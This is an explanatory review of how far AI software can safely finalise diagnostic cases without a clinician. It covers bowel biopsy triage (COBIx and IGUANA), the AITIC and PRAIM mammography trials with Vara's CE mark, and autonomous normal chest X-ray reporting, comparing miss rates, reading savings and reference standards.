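Developers and clinicians would write the criteria together for each program, using six factors.

| Factor | What the team asks | Example |
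|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Does the task depend mainly on an image or test result? | Reading tissue slides suits the scheme better than intensive care, where patients vary and need constant adjustments |
| Clinical context | Does anything about the patient make the AI's answer less reliable? | A medical history that raises the risk of a rare disease |
| Criticality of the decision | How much does each possible result affect the patient's care? | A bowel biopsy can show a trivial change or cancer |
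| AI confidence | Has a study shown that higher confidence means higher accuracy? | A threshold below which every case goes to a clinician |
| AI failure modes | Which cases does the AI often get wrong, even within its scope? | Unusual forms of prostate cancer that one program struggled to detect |
| Human failure modes | Which cases do clinicians often get wrong? | Telling apart certain types of bowel polyp |

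The team first decides whether the type of task is suitable. If it is, they specify exactly which cases the software may handle, for example by body part, slide stain and patient age. They then consider the other five factors together, and review the criteria whenever the software changes.

Jia and colleagues give no formula, but their factors fit the rule for finalising cases, under which a clinician's reading is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, *p* × *s* × *M*, exceeds the burden of the reading. Clinical context changes *p*, the probability of disease, and criticality changes *M*, the harm from missing it. Human failure modes lower *s*, the chance that the clinician would find the disease. AI failure modes are cases in which the software's estimate of *p* is wrong. A single confidence threshold does not adjust for any of these differences between patients.

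### What is wrong with using confidence alone?

Jia and colleagues think some decisions need a person even when the AI is confident. They object that CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to accept the AI's answer, doesn't account for how much is at stake. This is only partly fair, because a hospital using CoDoC chooses how heavily to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. But the same weight applies to every missed cancer, however serious, and the AI can still issue an abnormal result by itself.

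They criticise a chest X-ray system for a different reason. It finalises only the X-rays the AI is highly confident are normal and sends the rest through the usual workflow, so it doesn't use the AI on abnormal X-rays, where the software might point out something a radiologist would miss. Their own proposal is closest to decision referral, which also warns radiologists about suspicious mammograms they have judged normal. They object that decision referral selects cases using only the AI's prediction and confidence.

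Decision referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points, and that gain came entirely from the warnings. Jia and colleagues cite it as evidence that letting AI handle some cases can improve diagnosis, but it is better evidence for their shared route than for AI alone.

### Five patients with bowel biopsies

Their worked example is COBIx, a program that examines biopsies (small tissue samples) taken from the large bowel during an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. COBIx classifies each biopsy as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. An abnormality is either neoplastic (an abnormal growth, such as a polyp or cancer) or non-neoplastic (such as inflammation), and either urgent or non-urgent.

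A quality check first sends a pathologist any slide that is blurred or folded, has too little bowel tissue or includes tissue from elsewhere. Five adults whose slides pass this check could take these routes:

| Patient | COBIx result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal endoscopy | Confidently normal | COBIx alone |
| Abnormal endoscopy | Confidently normal | A pathologist, because the two findings conflict |
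| Any endoscopy result | Confidently abnormal | A pathologist with AI support, sooner if the result is urgent |
| Any endoscopy result | Not confident | A pathologist, who can ask to see the AI's prediction |
| Past transplant and possible graft-versus-host disease | Not used | A pathologist alone |

The first two patients could have identical slides and scores and differ only in their endoscopy findings. The transplant patient shows why a confidence threshold may not be enough. In graft-versus-host disease, donor immune cells attack the patient's body. COBIx has not learned to recognise this rare condition, so it might classify the biopsy as normal with high confidence.

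Criticality explains how the patient with a confidently abnormal result is handled. It is also built into COBIx's classifications. Even a small area of cancer or severe precancerous change makes the whole slide abnormal, so a pathologist must see it.

Giving pathologists the option to see uncertain predictions is harder to justify. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, uncertain predictions were the ones that made radiologists less accurate. Pathologists may respond differently, but hiding these predictions would be more cautious until somebody tests this.

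The example leaves out human failure modes. Jia and colleagues explain that the cases pathologists find difficult are varied and poorly defined, and that COBIx may struggle with them too.

### How accurate is the software?

The main published results are for a related program, IGUANA, which only separates normal from abnormal slides. It represents each slide as a network of glands and measures 25 features of each gland, such as its shape and the number of inflammatory cells nearby. Graham, Minhas and colleagues developed and tested it on 5,054 slides from Coventry, where the AUC was 0.98, then tested it on 1,537 slides from three other centres, where the AUC averaged 0.97 (*Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning*, 2023).

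At a sensitivity of 99%, IGUANA cleared about 54% of normal slides. As a share of all slides, that was much less:

| Source of slides | Cleared at 99% sensitivity | Cleared at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 32% | 44% |
| South Warwickshire | 31% | 46% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 17% | 30% |
| Portuguese laboratory | 13% | 19% |

These figures are based on thresholds that give exactly the intended sensitivity at each centre. A hospital would have to set its threshold in advance and might miss the target.

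Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, examined the abnormal Coventry slides that IGUANA had called normal. At the less cautious setting they used, IGUANA missed 220 slides, or 10.4% of the abnormal ones. At 99% sensitivity it would have missed about 21. The missed slides came from 164 patients, and the reviewers could assess the full consequences for 129 of them.

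For 114 of those 129 patients, the miss would have caused no harm, often because another biopsy from the same patient had revealed the problem or the doctor had already removed a low-risk polyp. The other 15 would have suffered some harm, mostly minimal but major in one case. The misses included a rare form of cancer. If each missed slide had been the patient's only one, 57% of the misses would have caused some harm, so the low rate of harm depends on the software reading all of a patient's biopsies.

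A confidence threshold might not catch some misses. IGUANA's gland features did not cover granulomas (clusters of immune cells) or spirochaetosis (a bacterial infection). In one slide, IGUANA detected a small precancerous area but called the slide normal because the rest looked healthy. COBIx's strict treatment of high-risk features addresses part of this problem, but the area in this slide was low-grade.

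Results for IGUANA are only a guide to COBIx, which combines a different set of methods. A larger test of COBIx has involved ten British centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), last updated in June 2026, lists the study as completed with 10,594 cases enrolled but contains no results.

*COBIx* (2025), the study protocol from University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust, requires the COBIx software to have a sensitivity of at least 95% and a negative predictive value of at least 90%. The researchers lowered both requirements from 98% in March 2024. In the laboratories they surveyed, an average of 34.5% of large-bowel biopsies were normal. With that mix, software that only just passed would report about 328 of every 1,000 biopsies as normal, and 33 of those would be abnormal. Many of the misses might be harmless, and an endoscopy check could catch others, but passing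 alone would not show that COBIx was safe to use without a pathologist.

### Where the endoscopy check may fail

IGUANA was particularly likely to miss microscopic colitis, a bowel inflammation that typically causes long-lasting watery diarrhoea. It missed 29% of slides with one form and 46% with the other. Microscopic colitis accounted for 5 of the 15 harmful misses that Evans and colleagues identified.

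The bowel usually looks normal at endoscopy in people with this condition, so doctors need a microscope to diagnose it. If COBIx has the same weakness, such a patient could, like the first patient in the table, have a biopsy classified as normal with high confidence, a normal endoscopy and no review by a pathologist. The endoscopy check works best for diseases that are visible to the camera.

A rule based on symptoms might help. Jia and colleagues suggest sending a biopsy to a pathologist if a clinician suspects spirochaetosis, which changes the tissue very little. But doctors often take biopsies from a normal-looking bowel because the patient has persistent diarrhoea. Sending all of these patients' biopsies to pathologists would remove many of the cases that COBIx might otherwise finalise.

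### Role separation

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a related proposal for radiology in July 2025. They called for role separation, in which AI and radiologists have distinct responsibilities instead of both doing all the work. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that AI and radiologists could split the work by part of the workflow or by type of case.

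Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a model in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each scan is. This model resembles the three routes that Jia and colleagues propose.

Dividing the work by task can keep clinicians involved in every case. AI could prepare every case and draft every report while a radiologist still made each diagnosis. Mistakes in the preparation could then affect cases the radiologist reads, for example if the AI's summary of a patient's history left out an important illness.

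The proposals differ most over how much clinicians and AI should work on the same cases. Rajpurkar and Topol want less of this shared work, because radiologists sometimes follow AI too readily and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. Jia and colleagues would ideally use both perspectives for the most critical decisions. The experiments in which people with AI did worse than AI alone support Rajpurkar and Topol's view, but the cancers that radiologists found through PRAIM's warnings support using both perspectives. Showing only confident abnormal predictions, as Jia and colleagues suggest, would keep these warnings while avoiding some harmful advice.

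The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that dividing roles well between AI and radiologists may let each compensate for the other's limitations, because their errors only partly overlap. This works if each case goes to whichever is more likely to get it right.

### What would the extra rules cost?

Jia and colleagues report no trial of their full scheme. The closest evidence is the small chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, in which adding a shared route made the system more accurate. That system learned its routing from past results, so the study did not test rules that clinicians wrote using the six factors.

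A rule that sends biopsies back to pathologists when the endoscopy was abnormal can reduce missed disease, but it also reduces the work saved. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 biopsies, of which 345 are normal, and its software clears 54% of the normal ones at a sensitivity of 99%. The software would finalise 193 biopsies, about 7 of them abnormal. If the endoscopy was abnormal for 5 of those 7 and for 40 of the 186 normal ones, the rule would prevent 5 misses and send 45 biopsies back. If it was abnormal for only 2 of the 7, the rule would prevent 2 misses and still send 42 back.

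Jia and colleagues would probably accept the smaller saving, since they want automation only where it is safe to rely on AI. They also argue that using existing clinical information can keep the extra demands low. But that information may be difficult to obtain. The COBIx protocol allows for requesting endoscopy data from a separate provider, and excludes cases with missing information. A working service could send those cases to a pathologist, but the AI would then finalise even fewer.

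Sending more cases to clinicians can also overload them with unnecessary work. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends expanding autonomy in stages and checking at each stage whether the system is doing this.

Some people who propose the scheme could profit from it. David Snead and Simon Graham own shares in Histofy, which owns the program, according to the University of Warwick's *COBIx*. Harriet Evans has done occasional work for the company. All three helped write the study of IGUANA's errors. Snead also leads the ten-centre study, although a university trials unit is responsible for comparing COBIx's results with the pathologists' diagnoses.

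That study could at least test the endoscopy rule, because its researchers collected a colonoscopy report for each case. They can count how many missed diseases the rule would catch and how many normal biopsies it would send back to pathologists.

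## What happened when AI finalised normal mammograms?

Researchers have gone further in testing partial autonomy in breast screening than in pathology. In AITIC, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, software labelled almost two-thirds of exams as normal, and the partly autonomous strategy still found more cancers than standard double reading. The increase came entirely from exams that radiologists still read with AI support. In the exams the software labelled normal, the strategy missed 11 cancers that radiologists without AI had found.

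### From simulations to a trial

For years the evidence consisted of simulations. Sossavi and colleagues include a Danish one from 2022, with 114,421 exams, in which software cleared the exams with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest. This approach would have cut initial readings by 63%, found 779 cancers instead of 791 and recalled 2,357 women instead of 2,898. In a Swedish simulation using three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis), clearing about half the exams reduced cancers found from 127 to 121 and recalls from 532 to 415.

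Sossavi and colleagues pooled four simulations with the MASAI trial and found that detection was practically unchanged and recalls were 11% lower. Each study's threshold had been chosen to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity, which makes the detection result less reassuring.

The screening unit in Córdoba ran its own simulation on 15,987 pairs of exams from 2015 and 2016, according to AuntMinnie. It then tested the idea in AITIC. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The women in AITIC were aged 50 to 71 and attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Their exams comprised 17,333 two-dimensional mammograms and 13,968 tomosynthesis exams.

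OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the investigators assessed every exam under two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, a program called Transpara first scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 7 were counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with AI support.

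Because radiologists also read every exam for the standard strategy, no woman's result depended on the software alone. The service confirmed cancers that only one strategy had found, so it must have recalled women whom either strategy selected. This made the trial safer and revealed cancers in exams the software had cleared, which a service would miss if its radiologists stopped reading those exams.

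| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

Readings fell by 63.6%. The investigators had set a noninferiority margin of 5%, relative to the standard strategy, for both detection and recall. The detection rate was noninferior and significantly higher, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the margin.

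AuntMinnie and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both describe recall as noninferior, which cannot be right because the observed increase was nearly three times the margin. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the trial aimed to save more than half of the readings without worsening detection or recall. It met its aims for readings and detection but not for recall.

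The published figures imply about 222 additional recalls, of which 30 led to a cancer diagnosis and 192 did not. That is roughly six false recalls for each additional cancer, about the same ratio as in standard reading.

The simulations had predicted fewer recalls. Clearing an exam with AI can prevent a recall but can't cause one, so radiologists must have recalled considerably more women from the exams they still read than they would have without AI. About 2% of those exams contained a known cancer, compared with 0.8% of all exams, and the software had marked suspicious areas on them. Either the higher cancer rate or the marks could have made radiologists quicker to recall women. The simulations had assumed that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before, and that assumption was wrong in this trial.

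### Separating autonomy from AI support

Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the standard strategy alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams that the software had cleared, and 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with AI support and judged normal.

Autonomy therefore reduced the number of cancers detected by 11. Supported reading found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, but missed 13 that the standard strategy found, a net gain of 41. Subtracting the 11 lost through autonomy gives the overall gain of 30.

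The AI did not necessarily cause radiologists to miss those 13 cancers, because two pairs of radiologists reading the same exams without any software would each find some cancers that the other pair missed. But that variation runs in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain an imbalance as large as 54 to 13.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The figure of 11 leaves out 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the software. A like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

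Most of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were subtle. ScreenPoint reports that for 91% of them (10 of the 11), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) explains that Córdoba's programme recalls a woman if either reader asks for it, without arbitration. In a programme with arbitration, colleagues might have overruled some of those single readers, and clearing the exams would then have led to fewer than 11 additional missed cancers.

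The software cleared 19,917 exams, so the strategy saved about 3,600 readings for each cancer it missed this way. If missing a cancer is as bad as wasting 2,000 readings, as in the earlier example, clearing the exams was worthwhile. The equivalent figure for exams tagged as normal in PRAIM was about 11,600.

### Different results for tomosynthesis

The balance of loss and gain differed between the two kinds of exam. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from the detection rates OncoDaily reports.

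| | Two-dimensional mammograms | Tomosynthesis | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| Cancers lost in cleared exams | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Net gain in exams read with AI | About 30 | About 11 | 41 |
| Overall change in cancers found | About +28 | About +2 | +30 |

With two-dimensional mammograms, AI missed about one cancer for every 5,400 exams it cleared on its own, while the AI strategy as a whole found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. The recall rate among these women rose by 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all the additional recalls in the trial.

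With tomosynthesis, letting AI clear exams lost about one cancer per 1,000 cleared. This cancelled most of the gain from AI support, and neither detection nor recall differed significantly from standard reading. It saved only about 2,000 readings for each cancer lost. By the earlier valuation, that saving roughly equalled the harm from the lost cancer, before counting any false recalls avoided.

Eleven cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely, although a split of nine to two would be unusual if the risk were the same for both kinds of exam. The software may be worse at scoring tomosynthesis, or tomosynthesis may have let radiologists see more of the cancers in the cleared exams. AuntMinnie reports that Elías-Cabot's team called for further research on how AI performs on tomosynthesis.

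*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a better result from a Norwegian simulation of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams. Using a commercial program to choose which exams to read would have removed about 70% of human reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the nine lost cancers were around a tenth of the tomosynthesis cancers, if standard reading found these at about its average rate. A service that uses tomosynthesis therefore can't assume that either figure would apply to its own exams.

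### The missing comparison

AITIC tested a strategy that combined AI support and autonomy against one that used no AI. A service that already has the software would instead choose between letting it clear low-scoring exams and having radiologists read every exam with AI support. Comparing these two options would isolate the effect of autonomy.

As a rough estimate from the trial's numbers, if radiologists with AI had also read the cleared exams and found the same 11 cancers, they would have found 239 in total instead of 228. This would have required 39,834 more readings.

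However, radiologists reading those exams with AI might not have found all 11. The radiologists who did find them were working without AI and did not know that the software had given the exams low scores. If they had known, they might have looked less carefully.

Some evidence for this comes from the year before AITIC began, when radiologists in Córdoba double-read every exam and could see Transpara's output. Elías-Cabot and colleagues report that Transpara rated 7,917 of that year's 11,998 exams as low risk, and that radiologists found one cancer in those low-risk exams. They would have found about four if they had detected cancers at the same rate as unaided radiologists did in AITIC's cleared exams.

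PRAIM shows a similar difference. Its software tagged exams as normal in both groups, but only radiologists who used the AI viewer could see the tag. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged exams in the AI group (about 1 in 7,700) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (about 1 in 4,300). The PRAIM paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reports that radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged exams.

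The Córdoba result could be chance, and PRAIM's two groups contained different mixes of exams. Still, both results are what we would expect if radiologists find fewer cancers when they know the software has rated an exam normal. If they do, having radiologists stop reading those exams would lead to fewer extra missed cancers at a service that already shows them the rating than at one that doesn't.

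Autonomy may also have produced part of the gain of 41. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, give three reasons why radiologists might find more cancers after software has cleared some exams. The radiologists have fewer exams to read, a higher proportion of those exams contain cancer, and they know the software did not clear them. Radiologists who had to read every exam would lose these advantages, even with AI support.

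Bernstein and colleagues propose subtracting any such gain from the cancers lost. They illustrate this with 114,229 American mammograms, which they scored with an open-source program called Mirai:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers in cleared exams | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining exams | 129 | 66 |
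| Net loss if radiologists now found 30% of those missed cancers | None | 121 |

At the lower threshold, radiologists would more than make up for the 30 lost cancers if they found 30% of the 129 missed ones. At the higher threshold, more cancers are lost and fewer missed ones remain for radiologists to find. The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much clearing exams improves radiologists' reading of the rest.

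In AITIC, radiologists detected nearly four times as many additional cancers in the exams they read as the 11 that were missed in the exams AI cleared. But weighing that gain against the loss is reasonable only if autonomy helped produce the gain. If the AI's marks and scores produced it, a service could detect the additional cancers without missing the 11.

In the earlier year in Córdoba, when radiologists had AI support on every exam, they found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.8 in a matched group screened the year before without AI. The increase of 3.2 is about three times the increase in AITIC, although its confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 5.4. Recall rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the same percentage-point increase as in AITIC, so AI support can apparently raise recall even when AI finalises no exams.

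This comparison is much weaker than a paired trial because different women attended in the two years, and the comparison year began in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting health services. The increase in detection was also larger for tomosynthesis than for two-dimensional mammograms, the reverse of AITIC's result.

AITIC may already have collected the missing data. Its registry entry, as reproduced by the software company Veeva, describes "double reading of all cases with and without Transpara software". Taken literally, this means that radiologists using AI also read the exams that scored 1 to 7. The reported results compare only the two main strategies.

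### Why the trial could not count interval cancers

In AITIC, a woman received a normal result only if neither strategy led to a recall, so any interval cancer was one that both strategies had missed. If only one strategy found a cancer, doctors could diagnose it straight away, so nobody can observe when it would have appeared under the other strategy alone.

The trial therefore cannot show what would have happened to the women with the 11 cancers in cleared exams. Some of the cancers might have caused symptoms within months, and others might have been found at the next screening round two years later. If all 11 had become interval cancers, they would have added 0.35 per 1,000 women. That is a fifth of the rate in MASAI's control group, and the largest increase MASAI's investigators were prepared to accept. A randomised trial would probably need at least as many women as MASAI (105,915) to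 rule out an increase of this size.

A paired trial also cannot show whether finding more cancers led to fewer dangerous ones later. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more cancers in situ, which implies about 16 and 14 extra cases respectively. Some of these might never have caused harm. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of invasive tumours that were small, low-grade or had not spread to the lymph nodes. Treating such tumours early can prevent serious illness, but the slowest-growing ones might have been just as treatable two years later.

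Studies that follow women for longer find more cancers among the exams that software scores as low risk. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, applied the version of Transpara used in AITIC to 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The 68% of exams that scored 1 to 7 accounted for 32 of the 737 cancers found at screening, but 61 of the 200 interval cancers diagnosed in the following two years.

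About 1 in 2,500 of these low-scoring exams came from a woman whose cancer was found at screening. Including interval cancers raises the figure to 1 in 860. Letting AI clear the exams would not have caused the 61 interval cancers to be missed, because two radiologists had already cleared those women, and some of the tumours were probably invisible at the time. But it would have removed any chance of a radiologist with AI support noticing the visible ones.

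On Norwegian exams, a newer version of Transpara gave low scores to almost the same share of exams as the older version, but to only 10 of the cancers found at screening instead of 32. AITIC may therefore overstate how many cancers current software would lose in two-dimensional mammograms. However, the number of interval cancers with low scores rose from 61 to 67. The Norwegian exams were all two-dimensional and came from one model of Siemens machine, so they don't show whether the newer version would have caught the tomosynthesis cancers that AITIC lost.

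### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara, which makes the software tested in PRAIM, announced that it had received a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the European Union, for what it calls autonomous triage. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes this as the first regulatory clearance anywhere for AI that closes a breast screening case without a radiologist.

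The certificate lets the software report exams it classifies as clearly normal. It applies only to organised population screening, so it doesn't cover women who seek help because of a symptom. The device is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Vara attributes the approval largely to a monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading.

All other exams must go to "at least one radiologist", according to Vara's press release (2026). A programme could therefore let the software finalise normal exams and have only one radiologist read each of the rest. Neither AITIC nor PRAIM tested that combination, because both kept two readers for exams the software did not classify as normal.

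Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for its certificate. But PRAIM, which Vara funded, tested AI-supported double reading rather than autonomous triage.

The PRAIM researchers estimated what would have happened under autonomy by recalculating the results as if nobody had read the exams AI tagged as normal. The estimated cancer detection rate was 16.7% higher than in the control group (confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%), compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every exam. The estimated recall rate was 15.0% lower than in the control group, instead of 2.5% lower.

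This estimate is a version of the comparison missing from AITIC, and it suggests that autonomy would lose very few cancers. However, it counts a cancer as lost only if radiologists found it in a tagged exam, and those in the AI group who used the viewer had seen the tag. If the tag made them less careful, the true loss would be larger. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams in the same way, which was not the case in AITIC.

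The certificate may still have been justified, because the independent assessment body that approved the device may have examined evidence that Vara has not published. Vara has not said which body it was. Transpara, by contrast, has been tested in a prospective trial of partial autonomy, but ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

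Vara says that autonomous triage is available to programmes across Europe, subject to national guidelines. Neither the company's announcements nor the press coverage names a programme that has adopted it. In a post the same day, Vara wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow" and were not meant to. Radiologists may also resist it. Sossavi and colleagues cite a survey in which British breast screening readers favoured letting AI partly replace one reader but rejected full automation.

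Other prospective trials of autonomous clearing are hard to find. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 screening sites, which is testing whether AI can replace the second reader. The first reader is still human, so the trial will not show what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram. Vara expects its certificate to make prospective research on autonomous systems in working screening programmes easier.

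## How reliable is AI that finalises chest X-rays, retinal images and skin lesions?

Chest X-ray results are harder to check than screening mammograms, where years of follow-up reveal most of the missed cancers. An X-ray can show anything from pneumonia to an old rib fracture, and radiologists often disagree about whether a faint shadow is there. In the largest studies that graded the errors, between one in 400 and one in 1,100 of the X-rays that software classed as normal had a finding that mattered. Software for diabetic eye disease goes further and issues a result for every readable image. Some patients in NHS skin cancer services can be discharged without a dermatologist looking at their lesion.

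### Early studies of chest X-rays

The British company Behold.ai designed its program red dot to report the most clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Tom Dyer and colleagues tested it on 3,887 past X-rays in 2021. It cleared 15% of them, about 580, but 13 of those were abnormal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026).

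Two NHS trusts later used red dot for patients whose GPs had requested an X-ray. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4,654 of these X-rays from six weeks in April and May 2023. All five researchers worked for Behold.ai. The program cleared 930 X-rays, and radiologists found something abnormal in 36 of them, or 3.9%. None of these findings suggested a serious illness. Ten were long-standing bone changes, such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor images that cut off part of the lungs or showed the patient at an angle.

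At the trusts, a radiologist still audited every X-ray the software cleared, nearly always within 24 hours. The auditors read only cleared X-rays, so they presumably knew the software's result and may have looked less carefully. Even with no serious miss found among 930 X-rays, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 310. The trusts did not clear exactly 20% of X-rays in live use, because the researchers produced that figure by adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

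ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does the same job. In 2023, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Chest radiologists re-read every image without seeing the AI results and judged 72% of them abnormal. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), but these made up only 7.8% of the total.

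ChestLink also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. Nine showed trivial changes, such as mild wear of the spine. The tenth showed pneumonia so faint that the original radiology report had also called the image normal (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays*, 2023). A CT scan five hours later revealed the pneumonia.

ChestLink identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the original reports, but the researchers rejected this comparison. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 64% of the abnormalities missing from the reports were unremarkable ones, which these hospitals do not routinely mention. A radiologist could also match ChestLink's sensitivity by calling almost every X-ray abnormal, but these radiologists recognised 91.8% of the normal X-rays, compared with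 28% for ChestLink.

Plesner's group then looked for a suitable threshold, using a commercial program on X-rays from 1,961 patients. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that, at sensitivities of 98% or more, the program correctly cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the X-rays with nothing clinically significant on them. The researchers also set the program to miss 158 abnormal X-rays, the same number the radiology reports had missed. The program's misses were, on average, more serious for the patient than those in the reports. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists interpret an image with the patient's condition in mind. Software therefore needs a higher sensitivity than a radiologist to be equally safe.

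### Who decides that an X-ray is normal?

All these results depend on a reference standard, the judgement that researchers treat as the truth. Few patients have a CT scan soon enough to settle what the X-ray showed, so most studies use the radiologist's original report, a single auditor or a panel that re-reads the images. The same software can have a different miss rate depending on which standard a study uses.

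*Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022) shows how often radiologists disagree about whether a chest X-ray is normal. Two radiologists independently read each of 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospital sites, and a third settled any differences. The first two agreed on whether an X-ray was normal in only 82% of cases. The AI software, Red dot, cleared 751 X-rays as normal, of which 28 were abnormal according to the final verdict. One of the first two radiologists had also called each of those 28 normal, so none would have counted as mistakes if the study had taken that radiologist's opinion as the truth.

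Dyer and colleagues, who also worked for Behold.ai, take this as a sign that the 28 findings were subtle or subjective. That is reasonable, but some subtle findings are early cancers. The 28 included a small lung nodule, which might or might not have mattered.

Large studies can have tens of thousands of original reports, too many to read by hand, so researchers use language software to sort them into normal and abnormal, which introduces further errors. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022), a study of 9,579 X-rays from Oulu in Finland, at first counted 1,499 X-rays that the AI had correctly cleared. The researchers then found 46 more whose reports the language software had wrongly classed as abnormal. For another 147, radiologists re-read the X-rays together and decided that the reported abnormalities were insignificant. These corrections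 raised the number of correctly cleared X-rays to 1,692, with no change in the AI's output.

There is also no agreed definition of "normal". Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a normal X-ray for a healthy young adult may look different from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that some changes are expected after surgery. They want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use these systems. In the NHS study by Smith and colleagues, doctors at the trusts thought many of the 36 discrepancies were irrelevant to patients. Under a definition closer to everyday practice, the count fell to 22.

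The best standard depends on what a hospital wants to know. Comparing the AI with the original report shows what patients would lose if radiologists stopped reading the X-rays it clears, because an abnormality the radiologist overlooked would be missed with or without the AI. This comparison cannot show how many ill people receive a normal result. An expert panel finds more of those people, but it also counts changes on the X-ray that no doctor would act on. With either standard, somebody has to grade the misses by how much they matter.

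### A silent trial at five NHS sites

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, graded the misses in a much larger group of patients. They ran a silent trial, in which the software processes live cases but its output does not affect care. Over 12 months at five NHS hospital sites, the commercial program Annalise CXR analysed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classed 12,422 (20%) as normal. Language software sorted the radiologists' reports, and experts reviewed cases where the AI and the report disagreed.

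The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown of the X-rays that the AI called normal, if all the labelling errors were among the apparent misses:

| X-rays that the AI called normal | Number |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's report also normal | About 11,670 |
| Language software had mislabelled the report | 412 |
| Report mentioned an abnormality of little clinical importance | About 310 |
| Report mentioned a clinically significant abnormality | 31 |
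| Total | 12,422 |

The miss rate for the same X-rays therefore depends on what counts as a miss. It is 6% if every apparent disagreement counts, 2.7% after removing labelling errors, and 0.25% if only clinically significant misses count.

Storey and colleagues give an even lower figure, 0.05%, because they divide the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays, most of which would have gone to a radiologist anyway. Among the X-rays the software would have finalised, about 1 in 400 had a clinically significant miss.

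Most of the findings the software missed were subtle or overlapping lesions. These are hard for people to spot too, but radiologists had reported them, so such lesions could go unreported if nobody read the cleared X-rays. The trial could not count abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist had missed.

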